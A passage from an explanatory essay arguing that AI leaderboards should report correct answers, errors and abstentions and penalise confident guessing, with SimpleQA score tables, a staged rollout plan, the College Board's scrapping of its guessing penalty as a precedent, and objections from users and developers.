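In Europe, change could come through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that test results should carry over to real use. A developer whose users need the model to admit doubt could find that hard to show for a test that rewards guessing. But the requirement may not cover ordinary tests of factual knowledge, because it is in a chapter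 on safety and security.

Large buyers have the most freedom to act alone. A hospital group can write its own test questions, decide how many correct answers would make up for one error, and choose a supplier on that basis. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a draft four-stage method for building such tests, and NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on it. A private test does little to change public rankings, but if several large buyers asked for the same three counts, developers would have a commercial reason to produce them routinely.

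### A minimum package

These organisations could keep their own questions and still agree on five things:

- a standard way for a model to abstain;
- separate counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions;
- a common set of penalties;
- one headline metric that includes those penalties;
- continued publication of the old accuracy scores.

With a standard response for abstaining, such as "I abstain", graders would not have to interpret vague answers. Agents could instead use a tool, like AA-Briefcase's tool for abandoning a task.

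Ravikumar warns that requiring a standard abstention response would favour companies with closed models, which they can retrain to give it. Evaluators usually test open models with a fixed prompt, so the leaderboard should supply one that asks for the response. Every model would need the same wording, since Moon found that one extra line could greatly raise abstention. For models that do not follow such instructions, Ravikumar suggests inferring abstention by other means, such as generating several answers and checking how much their meanings differ.

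The penalties could be the ones in Kalai and colleagues' experiment (0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error). To get a single headline score, a leaderboard could convert each penalty to an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1 point and an error 0, then average the points for abstaining, which gives about 0.54. The table applies this scoring to the closed-rubric results on SimpleQA, per 100 questions.

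| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Headline score, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 72 → 77 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 53 → 66 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 51 → 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 55 → 59 |
| A program that never answers | 0 | 54 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises every headline score. Without it, GPT-5 and Grok 4 score slightly below a program that never answers, which is a fair warning to readers who need reliable facts. The old accuracy scores still matter because they show that both models, unlike the program, can answer many questions correctly.

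### Side metric first, headline later

Ravikumar proposes introducing the new scores in stages, following HELM's example. Leaderboards would first publish penalised scores and abstention rates beside accuracy on existing benchmarks. If these changed the rankings meaningfully, leaderboards would then make them the main scores. Ravikumar expects three problems: labelling unanswerable questions, choosing a penalty, and losing comparability with old results. Publishing both scores during the transition would deal with the loss of comparability.

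Evaluators may be able to rescore old results without running the models again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to keep full records of what each model received and how it responded. With those records, they can sort old answers into three outcomes and calculate penalised scores. This works only for closed rubrics, where the model isn't told about the penalty, because the models that gave the old answers had no chance to adjust to one.

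The danger is that a metric reported beside the main score remains secondary, as calibration error has on Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests themselves rather than simply add more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on the main leaderboards. Ravikumar's plan would eventually change the main tests too, but it depends on someone deciding when to do so.

Index publishers could announce the date of the switch when they first publish the side metric. They could also commit to changing their headline metric once a condition is met, for example when tests carrying half of their index's weight report all three outcomes. No publisher would then have to move first, and benchmark authors would know that their extra work would count. On the SimpleQA figures, weighting net score at 50% would make the safeguard worthwhile for three of the four models and leave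 Gemini 3 Pro close to break-even.

### How the College Board dropped its penalty

The College Board, a US exam provider, has made a large-scale scoring change in the opposite direction. Its Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which can earn school students university credit, used to deduct a fraction of a point for each wrong multiple-choice answer. The College Board (2010) ended the deduction with the May 2011 exams, and multiple-choice scores have since depended only on the number of correct answers.

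College Board spokesperson Jennifer Topiel told The Churchill Observer, a school newspaper, that research supported scoring both with and without the penalty. She told another school paper, The Black and White, that counting only correct answers would make it easier to compare results from different versions of an exam.

The change affected students within nine months of its announcement. College Board's *Student Score Distributions* records that nearly two million students took about 3.5 million AP exams in May 2011. Senior examiners set the boundaries between the five grades using statistical comparisons, past trends and their own judgement, so they could take account of a change in how students earned points. Universities continued to receive grades from 1 to 5.

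The SAT, the College Board's entrance exam, followed in 2016. Education Week (2014) reported that the purpose was to take some of the strategy out of test-taking. According to a later Education Week article (2014), which quoted head of assessment Cynthia Schmeiser, the College Board decided to publish draft materials almost two years ahead so that students and universities could prepare. College Board's *One Year Since First Administration in March 2016* reports that all US colleges accepted the new exam and that 1.67 million students in the class of 2017 had taken it by January 2017.

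The College Board could change its scoring because it controlled the questions, the marking and the scores it sent to universities. Neither students nor universities could choose the old scoring instead. The Dutch medical schools had no single owner, but they had already agreed to share one test. In AI, one organisation may write a benchmark, another may run it and a third may decide how much it counts. A developer can also leave an unflattering result out of the results table it publishes at launch.

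Even a central owner has competitors. The ACT had recently overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million test-takers in the class of 2013 against the SAT's 1.7 million, which may have given the College Board a reason to make its exam more appealing. A benchmark owner could face similar pressure to drop penalties if developers preferred to advertise results from tests without them.

### Objections from users and developers

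A company may lose customers if its model often says "I don't know". With the safeguard, GPT-5 left about 44% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered, up from 7%. Users notice immediately when a model doesn't answer but may never discover that an answer is wrong, so they could move to a rival that guesses, even if every leaderboard penalised guessing.

However, SimpleQA is unusually difficult, so the same safeguard should cause fewer abstentions on everyday questions. A product can also respond to doubt by searching the web or giving a clearly labelled guess. Customers who can check facts seem to care about errors, as the legal experts in Harvey's studies did. To find out what other customers want, a company could offer them both versions for several months and record which they kept using after learning which answers were wrong.

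Estimating uncertainty can also take a lot of computing, and the safeguard requires three responses instead of one. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their main experiment, which covered four models, 4,326 questions and five ways of stating the scoring. That is about 3 cents per question for each model and scoring statement. This is a small amount for a benchmark, but a company answering a billion questions a day would spend far more on such checks than on single answers.

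The new scoring does not require this method. Wei and colleagues used a three-way reward to train models to abstain in a single response, so most of the extra computing happens during training. A company could also reserve the compute-heavy check for questions about medicine or law, where errors do more harm. If leaderboards published the cost of each run, readers could see whether a model's lower error rate came from extra computing.

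A shared headline metric also cannot suit every use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may want to avoid missing any strong candidate, while another mainly wants to filter out unqualified ones. But accuracy has the same fault, because it sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero for everyone. If leaderboards publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, an employer or a hospital can recalculate the ranking with its own penalty for wrong answers, which accuracy alone does not allow.

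The hardest objection to answer is that organisations might agree on a bad metric and then struggle to change it. Under the formula in the Artificial Analysis index, a correct answer can sometimes lower a model's score. If every major leaderboard had copied that formula in January 2026, developers would have faced the same odd incentive on each one, and correcting it would have needed a second agreement. A shared metric also gives developers a single target, so they might train models to abstain on short factual questions, which are easy to mark automatically, without stopping them from guessing confidently in long reports.

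Leaderboards, labs and standards bodies would be safer agreeing firmly to report the numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions, and only provisionally on the formula that combines them. Those counts would remain useful under almost any later formula, so leaderboards could revise the penalties on a fixed date and recalculate earlier results. Some publishers could also keep different penalties or types of question, to catch models that do well only under the common rule. But too much variety would again weaken the incentive to admit uncertainty, because a developer could quote whichever score made its model look best.
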